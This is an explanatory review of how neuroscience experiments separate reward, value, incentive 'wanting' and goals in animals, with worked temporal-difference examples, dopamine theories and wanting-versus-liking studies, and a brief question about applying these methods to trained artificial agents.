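# Reward prediction, wanting, value and goals: how neuroscience separates them in animals, and what carries over to trained artificial agents

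## Reward, value, wanting and goals, and how experiments separate them

Neuroscientists who study motivated behaviour distinguish the reward an animal receives, the value it expects, how strongly a reward attracts it, and the goal it is heading for. In everyday behaviour these occur together. For example, a thirsty rat might run down a corridor to a port where it has found water before, while an electrode in its brain records a neuron firing faster as the rat gets closer. The firing could reflect how much water the rat expects and how soon, or how strongly the port, or a light above it, attracts the rat. It could also represent the port's location or the rat's planned route, or relate only to running.

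Running is a serious rival explanation. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* reports that recent work attributes a substantial share of ongoing activity in sensory and motor areas to movement. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* lists possible sources, including motor planning, internal copies of motor commands, feedback from the body, arousal and the brain's estimate of the effort a movement will take. All of these change during a single run to the port, as do the expected water and the remaining distance, so a recording of that run cannot show which of them the activity reflects.

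### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn by trial and error. A reward is a single number that the agent receives from its environment at each step. For the rat, water in the mouth corresponds to this number. An outcome is the specific thing the animal receives, such as water, a food pellet or a shock. A cue is a stimulus that has been paired with an outcome in the animal's experience, such as a tone that comes before water. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For each state, it gives the action to take or a probability for each possible action.

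The value of a state is the discounted sum of the future reward that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^{2} R_{t+3} + \cdots \mid S_t = s\right]$$

R is the reward at each coming step, 𝔼 is an average over chance events, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a drop of water worth 1 is at the end of the corridor. The rat's state has a value of 1 when it is one step from the drop, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three, although there is no water at any of those places. An action also has a value, which is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect after taking it.

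Many learning agents have an actor, which holds the policy and selects actions, and a critic, which estimates value in order to train the actor. The training signal is the reward prediction error, roughly the difference between the critic's estimate and what then happened. The critic affects behaviour only through this training, so if an engineer stopped the training and deleted the critic, the agent would behave as before. Other agents have no separate actor and take the action with the highest estimated value, so changing an estimate can change their behaviour at once.

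A pursued target is the object, place or state around which an agent is currently organising its behaviour, such that changing the agent's representation of the target would redirect the behaviour. Standard reinforcement learning has no separate term for this. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out that reinforcement learning models often treat highly rewarding states as end goals and high-value states as sub-goals, on the assumption that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. They doubt that this assumption covers all goals, and propose defining a goal as a preference ordering over the kinds of experience an agent might have. In their example, a rat prefers runs through a maze that tend to end at food when it is hungry, and runs that tend to end at water when it is thirsty.

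Their definition is broader than that of a pursued target, since a preference need not be guiding behavior at the moment. The example also shows that a value estimate, being a single number, does not specify a destination. The rat may stand in the same spot with an expected value of 0.9 on both days and set off in opposite directions.

"Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, keeps the quotation marks to distinguish it from conscious desire.

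### Changing one thing at a time

A trained animal usually heads for whatever has the highest value, and because delayed rewards are discounted, value rises with each step it takes in that direction. A neuron that responds to closeness to the reward port will therefore show much the same activity during the run as one that responds to expected reward.

To tell them apart, an experimenter can change the size of the drop while keeping the port in the same place. A value signal should then change, but a signal for the port's location should not. The opposite should happen if two ports offer equal drops and the rat is shown on each trial which one holds water. Starting the rat from another side of the room changes its route and turns while the port and drop stay the same. Value can also attach to an object instead of a place, such as a red target wherever it appears. *Prefrontal and Striatal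 Activity Related to Values of Objects and Locations* raises the possibility that the brain first computes values for objects and then converts them into values for the locations or actions that obtain them. Swapping the objects' positions separates object values from location or action values.

In practice, an experiment rarely changes only one of these quantities. A rat runs harder for a larger reward, so a neuron that fires more before large rewards could reflect either the value the rat expects or its effort and alertness. Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation* by adding the threat of punishment. A large reward and a punishment are at opposite ends of the value scale, but the prospect of either makes an animal try harder.

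Six rats learned to poke their noses into a port and sniff one of three odours. The first odour meant a correct response would earn three 0.05 ml portions of sugar water. The second meant one portion. The third also meant one portion for a correct response, but bitter quinine for a mistake. A light then showed the rat whether to go to the left or the right well. Because the light came on only after the odour had ended, neural firing during the odour could not depend on which way the rat was about to move.

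The rats moved faster when they expected a large reward or risked quinine than when they expected only a small reward, which confirmed that both raised motivation. Of 333 neurons recorded in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, 111 fired more during the odours. Of these, 57 also fired more when the reward arrived, and their average activity tracked value, since it was highest for the large reward and lowest for the quinine risk. Another 34 fired less when the reward arrived, and their average activity tracked motivation, since it was higher for both the large reward and the quinine risk than for the small reward alone.

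The design is convincing, but the claim of two populations is weaker than the averages suggest, because few individual cells met the description. Only about seven of the 34 neurons (21%) fired significantly more for the quinine risk than for the small reward, and about three did the opposite. Still, Bissonette and colleagues recount that Roesch and Olson had earlier used the same contrast in monkeys and found signals for expected value in the orbitofrontal cortex and for motivation in the premotor cortex.

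### Single and double dissociation

To test whether two functions depend on different parts of the brain, researchers look for dissociations. In a single dissociation, damage to one area impairs function A but leaves function B intact. This can be misleading, because A may be the harder task and suffer first from any damage. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, reserves the term double dissociation for cases where damage to a second area also impairs B but leaves A intact.

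*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes two tasks that the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues devised to determine whether rats learn places or movements. Both use a plus-maze, which has four arms in the shape of a cross. In the place task, the food stays in one arm while the rat starts from the north on some trials and from the south on others, so it has to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the response task, the food moves with the starting point, so the same turn always leads to it.

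A later version allows both solutions. The rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm, so it may learn either to go to that place or to turn right. Both produce the same behaviour during training, so the experimenter then tests the rat by starting it from the south. A rat that has learned the place goes west again, while one that has learned the turn goes right, into the east arm. Which solution rats use can change with practice. In an experiment that *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* tries to explain, rats took this test on days 8 and 16 of training, and untreated animals shifted towards repeating the turn.

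In the studies Goodman reviews, damage to the hippocampus impairs learning in the place task but not in the response task. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper and outer part of the striatum, does the reverse. Both tasks depend on the same hunger, senses and legs, so a fault in any of those cannot explain why learning is impaired in only one task. The two systems also seem to compete, since inactivating the hippocampus sometimes speeds up response learning.

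Another test, devaluation, bears more directly on goals. Experimenters make the food less valuable to the rat by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Running based on place learning then declines, while running based on a learned turn is affected relatively little. Two rats can therefore make the same run throughout training for different reasons, one because of what it expects to find at that place and the other because it has learned to turn right.

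*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of why a double dissociation is much stronger evidence than a single one. In the maze, suppose that success in the place task, C, and success in the response task, D, both depend on a single process p, and that neither gets worse as p increases. C is higher in rats with a damaged dorsolateral striatum than in rats with a damaged hippocampus, so p must be higher in the rats with striatal damage. But D is lower in those same rats, so p must also be lower in them. This is a contradiction, so a single process of this kind cannot explain both results.

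The proof excludes only that, and does not establish that the brain contains two self-contained modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work in which double dissociations emerge in distributed systems, including artificial neural networks, that have no separable parts in the strong sense. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* recounts the more general argument that a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for two processes to be distinct. Most experimenters still treat a dissociation as good evidence, and look for other kinds of evidence as well.

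### Decoding a signal and testing what it does

Most of the evidence comes from four methods. In recording, experimenters pick up neurons' electrical impulses with fine wires, or film a protein that glows when a neuron is active. A lesion permanently destroys tissue. *A robust role for motor cortex* explains that toxins such as ibotenic acid can kill the cell bodies in an area while sparing the nerve fibres that pass through it. Drugs can silence an area for minutes to hours. In optogenetics, experimenters give neurons a light-sensitive protein, then use light to excite or inhibit them. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* describes the timing of this method as precise to the millisecond.

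Researchers can decode a variable from neural recordings by training a statistical model to read it from the neurons' activity. Successful decoding doesn't prove that the neurons represent the variable. *Decoding the Brain* calls the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it deserves careful scrutiny. A powerful enough decoder could classify images from retinal activity, as *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* observes, but nobody would conclude that the retina's purpose is to classify images. Early timing isn't proof either, because information about a movement could reach the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body position, before the movement begins merely because the motor cortex had sent it a copy of the command.

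A brain area can encode information about a task without being needed to perform it. Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos (2026), in *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions*, taught mice to cross a box at one tone to avoid a foot shock and, in the hardest task, to stay put at another. They recorded inhibitory neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and in the visual cortex for comparison. Much of the prefrontal activity that looked related to the task followed movement or the sound of the cue itself, and the visual cortex had the same signals. After the team corrected for movement, a small subset of prefrontal neurons still encoded the rules of the hardest task. Yet inhibiting the prefrontal area with light barely impaired learning or performance, and the effect was no greater than that of inhibiting the visual cortex.

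Silencing a brain area can have no measured effect even if the animal normally uses that area, because other tissue can take over. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced an area of the parietal cortex on one side of the brain in four monkeys making left-or-right judgements. At first the monkeys avoided choices on the opposite side. In most sessions that bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by 500. The neurons were still silent, so other tissue must have taken over. Averaging over a whole session could have hidden the bias. The null result that Sajid and colleagues report is therefore good evidence that mice can manage without the medial prefrontal cortex, but weaker evidence that intact mice do not use it.

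Positive results can also mislead. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird experiment in which silencing one forebrain region disrupted behaviour only because it disturbed a second region downstream. The behaviour recovered once the second region had adjusted its activity.

Switching off a brain area is a blunt way to look for a signal that specifies the target an animal is pursuing, because the animal may fail for many other reasons. A more informative test is to change what the signal specifies and see whether the animal goes somewhere else. In a similar experiment cited by Jeurissen and colleagues, electrically stimulating parietal neurons that represented one of two choice targets gave monkeys a small bias towards that target. The stimulation might have redirected the choice, or it might have made the target seem more valuable. Excluding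 the second explanation requires controlling value in the stimulation experiment too.

### The main brain regions

Most of the relevant experiments concern six parts of the brain. Midbrain dopamine neurons release dopamine widely in the forebrain. Starkweather and Uchida describe how physiologists in the 1990s found that the activity of these neurons closely matches the reward prediction error. One of their main targets is the nucleus accumbens, which makes up most of the ventral striatum. The accumbens sends much of its output to the ventral pallidum, a small nearby structure that matters for both "wanting" and pleasure. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, has neurons that respond to expected outcomes and their worth. The hippocampus has neurons that fire when the animal is in particular places. The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe in primates,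 helps hold and order the steps of a task.

A trained artificial agent poses the same problem as the rat at the port, because its internal activity may represent expected future reward, the target it is heading for, or both. Which of the experiments that separate value from target in animals could also separate them in such an agent?

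## Dopamine as a reward prediction error

An agent could estimate the value of a state by waiting until a run ends and adding up the rewards. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, makes the wait unnecessary. Each time the agent moves from one state to the next, the algorithm takes the reward that has just arrived, adds the discounted value of the new state, and subtracts the value of the old one. The result is the temporal-difference error, δ, which gives the reward prediction error an exact form:

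$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one, r is the reward received on the way and γ is the discount factor. If the agent's estimates are correct, δ averages zero. If they aren't, the agent corrects its estimate for the old state:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the error the agent corrects at once.

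### A worked example

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 arrives one step later. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let the light's value start at 0. On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1 and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. On the third the error is 0.25 and the value reaches 0.875. If no juice comes on the fourth trial, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

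An error also occurs when the light comes on. The animal cannot predict when that will happen, so we assume that the value of the moment before stays at 0. The error therefore equals the light's current value.

| Trial | Light's value before | Error at light | Error at juice | Light's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
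| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

With training, the error moves from the juice to the light. If a tone always came one step before the light, the error at the light would raise the tone's value in the same way, and the error would then move back to the tone. This lets an agent learn the value of an early step in a long sequence, such as the first correct turn in a maze, even though the reward comes much later.

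### Recordings from monkeys

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate at the moment when the juice would have come, even though this was more than a second after the light and nothing in between marked the time.

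Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses, which depended on the timing of the reward as well as its amount. The neurons fired again at a fully expected drop of juice if it came half a second early or late. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth did not produce the same bursts.

To reproduce the well-timed dip, the model needs to track how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues therefore treated "one step since the light", "two steps since the light" and so on as separate signals, each with its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such intervals, and critics of the theory have since raised the same point.

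The equation also predicts that a sudden change in value should produce a brief dopamine response even without a reward. Harvard neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida describes a test of this in *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. His group put mice in a virtual corridor and teleported them closer to the reward or farther away. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose briefly after a forward jump and fell briefly after a backward one. If dopamine signalled value itself, it would have stayed at its new level after the jump, so the result favours the view that it signals the change in value.

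### Testing whether dopamine causes learning

These recordings don't show that the brain learns from the bursts. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. They used blocking, in which an animal fails to learn about a new cue because an older one already predicts the reward. Suppose training has given a tone a value of 1, and the experimenter then adds a light with a value of 0. If the animal's prediction is the sum of the two values, it expects a reward of 1 and receives 1. The prediction error is zero, so the light's value stays at zero however often the reward follows it.

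The team first confirmed that blocking occurred in their task. Rats learned to enter a port for sugar water during a 30-second sound. The experimenters then added a visual cue to the sound and gave the same sugar water. Other rats went through this second stage after training with a different sound, so the sugar water came as a surprise to them. When the experimenters later presented the visual cue alone, the first group spent less time in the port than the second.

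They then repeated the blocking procedure, but used optogenetics to create an artificial prediction error. During the second stage, they stimulated dopamine neurons in the midbrain for one second whenever the sugar water arrived, a time when these neurons would normally respond little. One control group received the same laser pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein. A second had the protein but received the pulses between trials. On the first test with the visual cue alone, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar water responded more than either control group. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

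The experimenters tested whether the stimulation made the sugar water itself more valuable, which would have given the rats a real surprise to learn from. They stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two equally preferred flavours, and the rats' preference did not change. They also tried the reverse of blocking by replacing the sugar water with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest in the port, while rats that received stimulation with the water largely kept responding. The next day, without stimulation, those rats still reached the port sooner after the cue than control rats did, but they no longer spent more time there.

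*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which monkeys saw two neutral images, each followed by juice. For one image, experimenters paired the juice with optogenetic stimulation of dopamine neurons. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer that image. Their dopamine neurons also responded to it more strongly.

This is good evidence that a burst of dopamine at the time of reward can cause learning, but it doesn't establish what the animal learns. A rat might enter the port because the visual cue has acquired value, or because it has learned that sugar water follows the cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* supports the second possibility. In its three experiments, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned relationships between events, with and without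 reward. The rats associated the earlier cues with the events that followed, including events that had no value, but the cues themselves did not acquire value.

### A circuit that could compute the error

If dopamine neurons carry δ, some circuit has to subtract the old value from the new one. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Uchida's group, proposes a circuit that connects the dopamine neurons with D1 neurons. These are output neurons of the striatum that have the D1 type of dopamine receptor.

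*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes experiments that trained mice by pairing an odour with stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. The researchers used stimulation instead of water because natural rewards activate much of the brain. The D1 neurons gradually responded more to the odour, as they do when mice learn to expect water. When the researchers stimulated the D1 neurons directly, the dopamine neurons fired a burst, and delayed inhibition then reduced their activity.

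This sequence could perform the subtraction. If the D1 neurons' activity represents value, the fast excitation adds the current value and the delayed inhibition subtracts the value from a moment earlier. The result is approximately γV(s′) − V(s), and the strength of the excitation relative to the inhibition acts as the discount factor γ. An animal with relatively weak excitation would therefore discount later rewards more steeply. Stimulating D1 neurons in untrained mice produced the same pattern, which suggests that the wiring exists before any learning.

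Neuroscientist Kauê Costa, who was not involved in the work, told Mesa that the team had measured changes in the mice's facial expressions, and that the case would be stronger if they showed an effect on the mice's choices. He also noted that the mice were awake, so other brain regions may have contributed. The circuit does not explain how the brain determines r, the value of the reward itself.

### Learning backwards from rewards

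The best-developed rival theory holds that animals learn by looking back for the causes of important events. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and their colleagues proposed it in 2022 and called it adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. The person searches their memory for a likely cause, settles on the restaurant and avoids it in future.

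In temporal-difference learning, an animal stores a prediction of what will follow a cue. In ANCCR, it stores how often the cue came before a reward, and works out the prediction from that. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, write the conversion as follows, with the arrow pointing left for the backward probability:

$$P(\text{cue} \rightarrow \text{reward}) = P(\text{cue} \leftarrow \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

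Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and receives 10 rewards, each just after a tone. Every reward followed a tone, so the backward probability, that a reward was preceded by a tone, is 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so the forward probability, that a tone is followed by a reward, is 0.1. The full model also subtracts how often the cue would have been present anyway and adjusts for other possible causes of the reward. In this model, a burst of dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough for the animal to look back for its cause. In common experiments this signal resembles a reward prediction error, so the two theories are hard to tell apart.

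In 2022, Jeong and her colleagues reported that ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in all 11 of their tests. In one test, mice repeatedly received sugar at unexpected times. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* explains that the classic model predicts a shrinking dopamine response, while ANCCR predicts the growing one that the researchers measured. The neuroscientist Joe Paton replied that his group had run the same tests and could explain most of the data with versions of the prediction-error model. In his view, the 2022 results ruled out one version of the model but not the whole class.

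Namboodiri regards that flexibility as a weakness. A temporal-difference model makes no predictions until a researcher defines its states, and with enough freedom in defining them, it could fit almost any result. He also finds it implausible that an animal continuously tracks the time since every cue that might matter.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish the two theories. They taught mice that water followed odour A 75% of the time and never followed odour B. Other trials were blank. They then gave some mice extra water without warning on 75% of the blank trials. Other mice received the same extra water, but a third odour, C, announced it. In both groups, half of all the water now came after odour A, so a calculation that looks back from the water to odour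 A gives the same result for both.

The two groups of mice nevertheless behaved differently. Those that received unannounced water licked less in response to odour A, while those that received announced water licked as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but by less in the mice that received announced water.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this through the value of the time between trials. The error at odour A is the discounted value of the odour minus the value of the moment before it. If those are 0.7 and 0.1, the error is 0.6. Unannounced water can arrive at any moment, so it makes the time between trials more valuable. If that value rises to 0.3, the error falls to 0.4, even though odour A still predicts the same amount of water. Announced water comes only after an odour and a delay, so it raises the value of the time between trials by less.

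The explanation depends on how the model represents the time between trials. Qian and colleagues found that a version with no states for that period predicted no change in either group, and a version with a perfect clock predicted similar falls in both. In the best-fitting version, the mouse is unsure whether the next trial is near and becomes more confident as time passes. Being able to choose between versions looks like the freedom that Namboodiri objects to, but the licking gave some independent support for the best-fitting one. After odour B, mice in the unannounced group stopped licking and gradually resumed as the next trial approached. A small neural network given only the odours and water and trained on temporal-difference errors also developed similar states without the researchers designing them. ANCCR did not reproduce the pattern of results under any of the 21,000 combinations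 of settings the team tried.

Jeong and colleagues reply that the mice may have treated odours A and C as partly interchangeable. Announced water would then still follow an odour that the mice partly equated with A, so it would do less to weaken the link with odour A. They say that ANCCR fits the data once it includes this generalisation, and point out that Qian's mice learned about odour C unusually fast.

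In a new test, mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time. The researchers then played tone A without sugar water for five daily sessions, until the mice stopped licking. In later sessions, the mice heard only tone B, which still led to sugar water half the time. The researchers then extinguished the response to B as well, restored the original arrangement, and measured how quickly the mice relearned.

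Animals usually relearn an extinguished cue quickly. Many prediction-error models explain this by assuming that the animal treats extinction as a new situation and keeps what it learned in the original one. If so, rewards that follow tone B days later should not affect the memory of tone A. ANCCR predicts that they will, because tone A does not precede those rewards. The mice relearned tone B quickly and tone A slowly, as ANCCR predicts. In a related experiment, the team suppressed dopamine neurons whenever sugar water followed tone B, and the mice then relearned tone A quickly. The neural-network approach that Qian and colleagues favoured did not reproduce the difference in relearning between two of the earlier groups.

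The rate of learning poses a further problem for models that count trials. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each pairing of cue and reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards. Over an hour, a mouse given a few widely spaced rewards therefore learns about as much as one given many, whereas in the simple update rule above, with a fixed α, more pairings produce more learning.

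ANCCR also has unresolved problems. Uchida argues that it does not reproduce the brief rises and falls in dopamine after teleportation, and that it needs untested assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when an omitted reward had a 90% chance of arriving than when it had a 10% chance. Each theory now needs an added assumption to explain the strongest experiment supporting the other. Recordings give the prediction-error account broader support, but the relearning results are the hardest for it to explain.

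### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Dudman and colleagues proposed in 2023 that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns, so in the notation above it would correspond to α instead of δ. As The Transmitter describes it, their model uses policy learning, in which experience adjusts the animal's policy directly. Part of their case is that dopamine neurons still respond to rewards an animal has learned to expect. The response shrinks with training but usually doesn't disappear, as a prediction error would if the reward were fully predicted.

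A falling learning rate is useful because it keeps a skilled animal from overreacting to one bad result. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 on 75% of trials and its value has settled at 0.75. If one trial then brings no reward, a learning rate (α) of 0.5 cuts the value to 0.375, while a rate of 0.05 cuts it only to about 0.71.

However, a prediction-error signal would also keep responding to reward after training, because with the same cue, each reward that arrives still produces an error of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The remaining response therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. A learning rate sets only the size of a change, so the learning-rate account needs another signal to determine the change's direction. Paton suggests that both accounts may be right about different parts of the brain.

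### Dopamine neurons that respond to other things

Both accounts are simplest if all dopamine neurons do the same job. They seemed to in the 1997 recordings, where different neurons responded similarly to different rewards. Their responses varied more in richer tasks. Engelhard, Witten, Daw and their colleagues reported in 2019 that some dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze responded to visual cues, and others to movement or to cognitive parts of the task. Daw told The Transmitter that he had expected the standard model to explain the data, and that it did not.

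Location explains part of this variety. Dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, respond to threats but not rewards, and seem to help mice learn to avoid danger. Researchers have also found "action prediction errors" there, which reflect how unexpected a movement was, regardless of its reward. In the ventral striatum, by contrast, Qian and colleagues found closely similar signals at all six sites they recorded. A result from one region may therefore not apply to dopamine elsewhere.

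Other findings are harder to assign to a region. Erin Calipari and her colleagues found that foot shocks trigger dopamine release, as rewards do, and that new stimuli cause the largest release. Work on songbirds suggests that what counts as a reward changes with the situation. Dopamine neurons in a singing male normally respond to water and to errors in his song. When a female answers him, they respond to her call and stop responding to the water or his song.

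Daw, Witten and their colleagues have tried to keep the theory by dividing the error among neurons. In their model, each dopamine neuron receives information about only some features of the world, such as movement or certain sights, and computes an error from them. Together, the errors of all the neurons make up the full reward prediction error. Dudman objects that the model matches the recordings only qualitatively.

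Some dopamine activity may also depend on features unrelated to value. A sensory prediction error is a mismatch between the expected and actual sensory properties of an event, even when the two are equally good. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that groups of dopamine neurons carry information about what the mismatch was, which a single number could not convey.

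### What a single number leaves out

In its standard form, the prediction error δ is a single number that reaches many brain areas at once. An unexpected apple and equally valued unexpected juice produce the same δ, and in the 1997 recordings they produced similar bursts of dopamine neuron activity. Schultz and colleagues recognised that an animal learning from this signal alone, without identifying which stimuli had caused it, might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They therefore expected other brain structures to identify the reward while dopamine supplied the error.

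An animal could use the prediction error, δ, to reach a destination, although δ, like a value estimate, does not specify one. Schultz and colleagues simulated a creature in an arena with blue, green and red blocks, of which blue held the most reward. The creature stored one weight for each colour. δ was positive when its gaze moved towards the blue block, because the expected value rose, and negative when its gaze moved away. If such a creature keeps going while δ is positive and otherwise tries a new direction at random, it can find its way to the blue block. δ indicates only whether the last step was an improvement, even though an observer would say that the creature was heading for the blue block. To send it to the red block instead, an experimenter would have to change its stored weights.

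## Wanting a reward without liking it

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Roy Wise put the idea most forcefully, proposing that food, sex and drugs are pleasant because they activate dopamine neurons, and that blocking dopamine causes anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. The evidence looked strong. Rats given drugs that block dopamine receptors work less for food, and rats that have lost most of their dopamine neurons ignore food in front of them and starve unless someone feeds them. Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues shared this view until their own results changed their minds.

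These experiments measured what a rat did to get food. A rat that stops pressing a lever may no longer enjoy the food, or it may still enjoy the food but no longer feel drawn to it. Telling these apart requires a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on the rat seeking anything.

### Facial and oral reactions to taste

In the taste reactivity test, an experimenter runs a little liquid into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so the rat tastes it without having to approach or choose it. Researchers count the rat's reactions on slow-motion video. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws, while bitter quinine makes them gape, shake their heads and rub their chins. Human babies make different faces to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and monkeys and apes react similarly.

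Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, use the positive reactions to measure "liking", the hedonic reaction to receiving a reward. They point out that the reactions change in the same circumstances as people's ratings of taste. Hunger makes sweet tastes more pleasant to people and increases rats' positive reactions to them, and a shortage of salt does the same for salty tastes. The reactions can also change when consumption does not. After damage to the central amygdala, a shortage of salt still increased rats' positive reactions to salty tastes but did not make them drink more salty liquid.

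### Rats without dopamine

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. They reported results only for the 12 that ate nothing voluntarily in the 17 days after surgery, and kept these rats alive by tube feeding. Refusal to eat was therefore a selection criterion, not a finding. They tested whether "liking" survived in rats that no longer sought food.

The 12 rats had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Eight had lost more than 98% in the dorsal striatum, and three of those had lost more than 99% in both areas. None of these groups showed fewer positive reactions to sugar than control rats. They also reacted more to a strong sugar solution than to a weak one, and they reacted as negatively to quinine as the controls did.

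The brainstem can produce these reactions on its own, so the toxin might have disconnected the brainstem from a forebrain that no longer registered pleasure. To test this, the experimenters gave eight of the depleted rats a new sweet solution three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill. When the rats next tasted the solution, they showed fewer positive reactions and many more negative ones, as control rats did. Rats with a surgically disconnected forebrain cannot learn to change their reactions in this way, so the depleted rats' forebrains must still have influenced their reactions.

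In a third experiment, diazepam, a sedative that normally increases "liking", increased positive reactions in both depleted and control rats. The average rose from about 5 to 14 in the three most depleted rats, but three rats were too few to establish the effect statistically.

The study used so few animals that it could have missed a modest loss of "liking", but Wise's hypothesis predicts a large one. The test can detect a large loss, because rats with damage to the ventral pallidum also stop eating, and they react to sugar with disgust. Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that their results show only that "liking" can continue with very little dopamine, and that dopamine might still contribute to it in a healthy brain. The rats also learned a new dislike, but this doesn't show whether they could have learned a new "like".

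### Incentive salience

Berridge and Robinson explain the results by dividing reward into three processes: "liking", learning which cues come before the reward, and incentive salience, or "wanting". Incentive salience can make a cue so attractive that animals will work just to see or hear it. They propose that dopamine is necessary only for "wanting". On this account, the depleted rats still "liked" sugar and could learn about it, but the sight and smell of food no longer attracted them.

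The depleted rats could register a reward and learn from what followed it without pursuing it, unlike an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The neuroscientist John Salamone offers a different account of what dopamine does. *Putting desire on a budget* describes his finding that changes in dopamine alter how hard animals will work for the food they prefer, but not which food they prefer when it is free. Dopamine might make animals more willing to work for food rather than make the food more attractive. Both accounts could explain why the depleted rats did not seek food without assuming that dopamine produces pleasure.

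### Raising dopamine

If dopamine increases "wanting" but not "liking", extra dopamine should make animals pursue a reward more eagerly without enjoying it more. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues tested this in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards* (2003). Their mutant mice had 10% of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine from synapses, and so had 70% more dopamine there. In a runway that led to a sweet reward, these mice left the start sooner than normal mice, paused less and were harder to distract, but their positive reactions to sugar were no greater. They also learned the task in fewer trials, so better learning might explain some of their eagerness.

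*Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward* (Wyvell and Berridge, 2000) used a design that largely excludes learning as an explanation. Rats learned to press one of two levers for sugar pellets. In separate sessions, they learned that a 30-second light came with free sugar. The experimenters then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, into the nucleus accumbens and turned on the light while the rats had access to the levers.

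The light made the rats press the sugar lever more, and amphetamine strengthened this effect. The rats received no sugar during the test, so the drug could not have worked by making the pellets taste better or by strengthening the effect of each reward. Before the test, they had never pressed the lever with the light on, so the extra pressing was not a learned habit of responding to the light. In a separate taste test, doses of amphetamine that increased "wanting" did not increase positive reactions to sugar.

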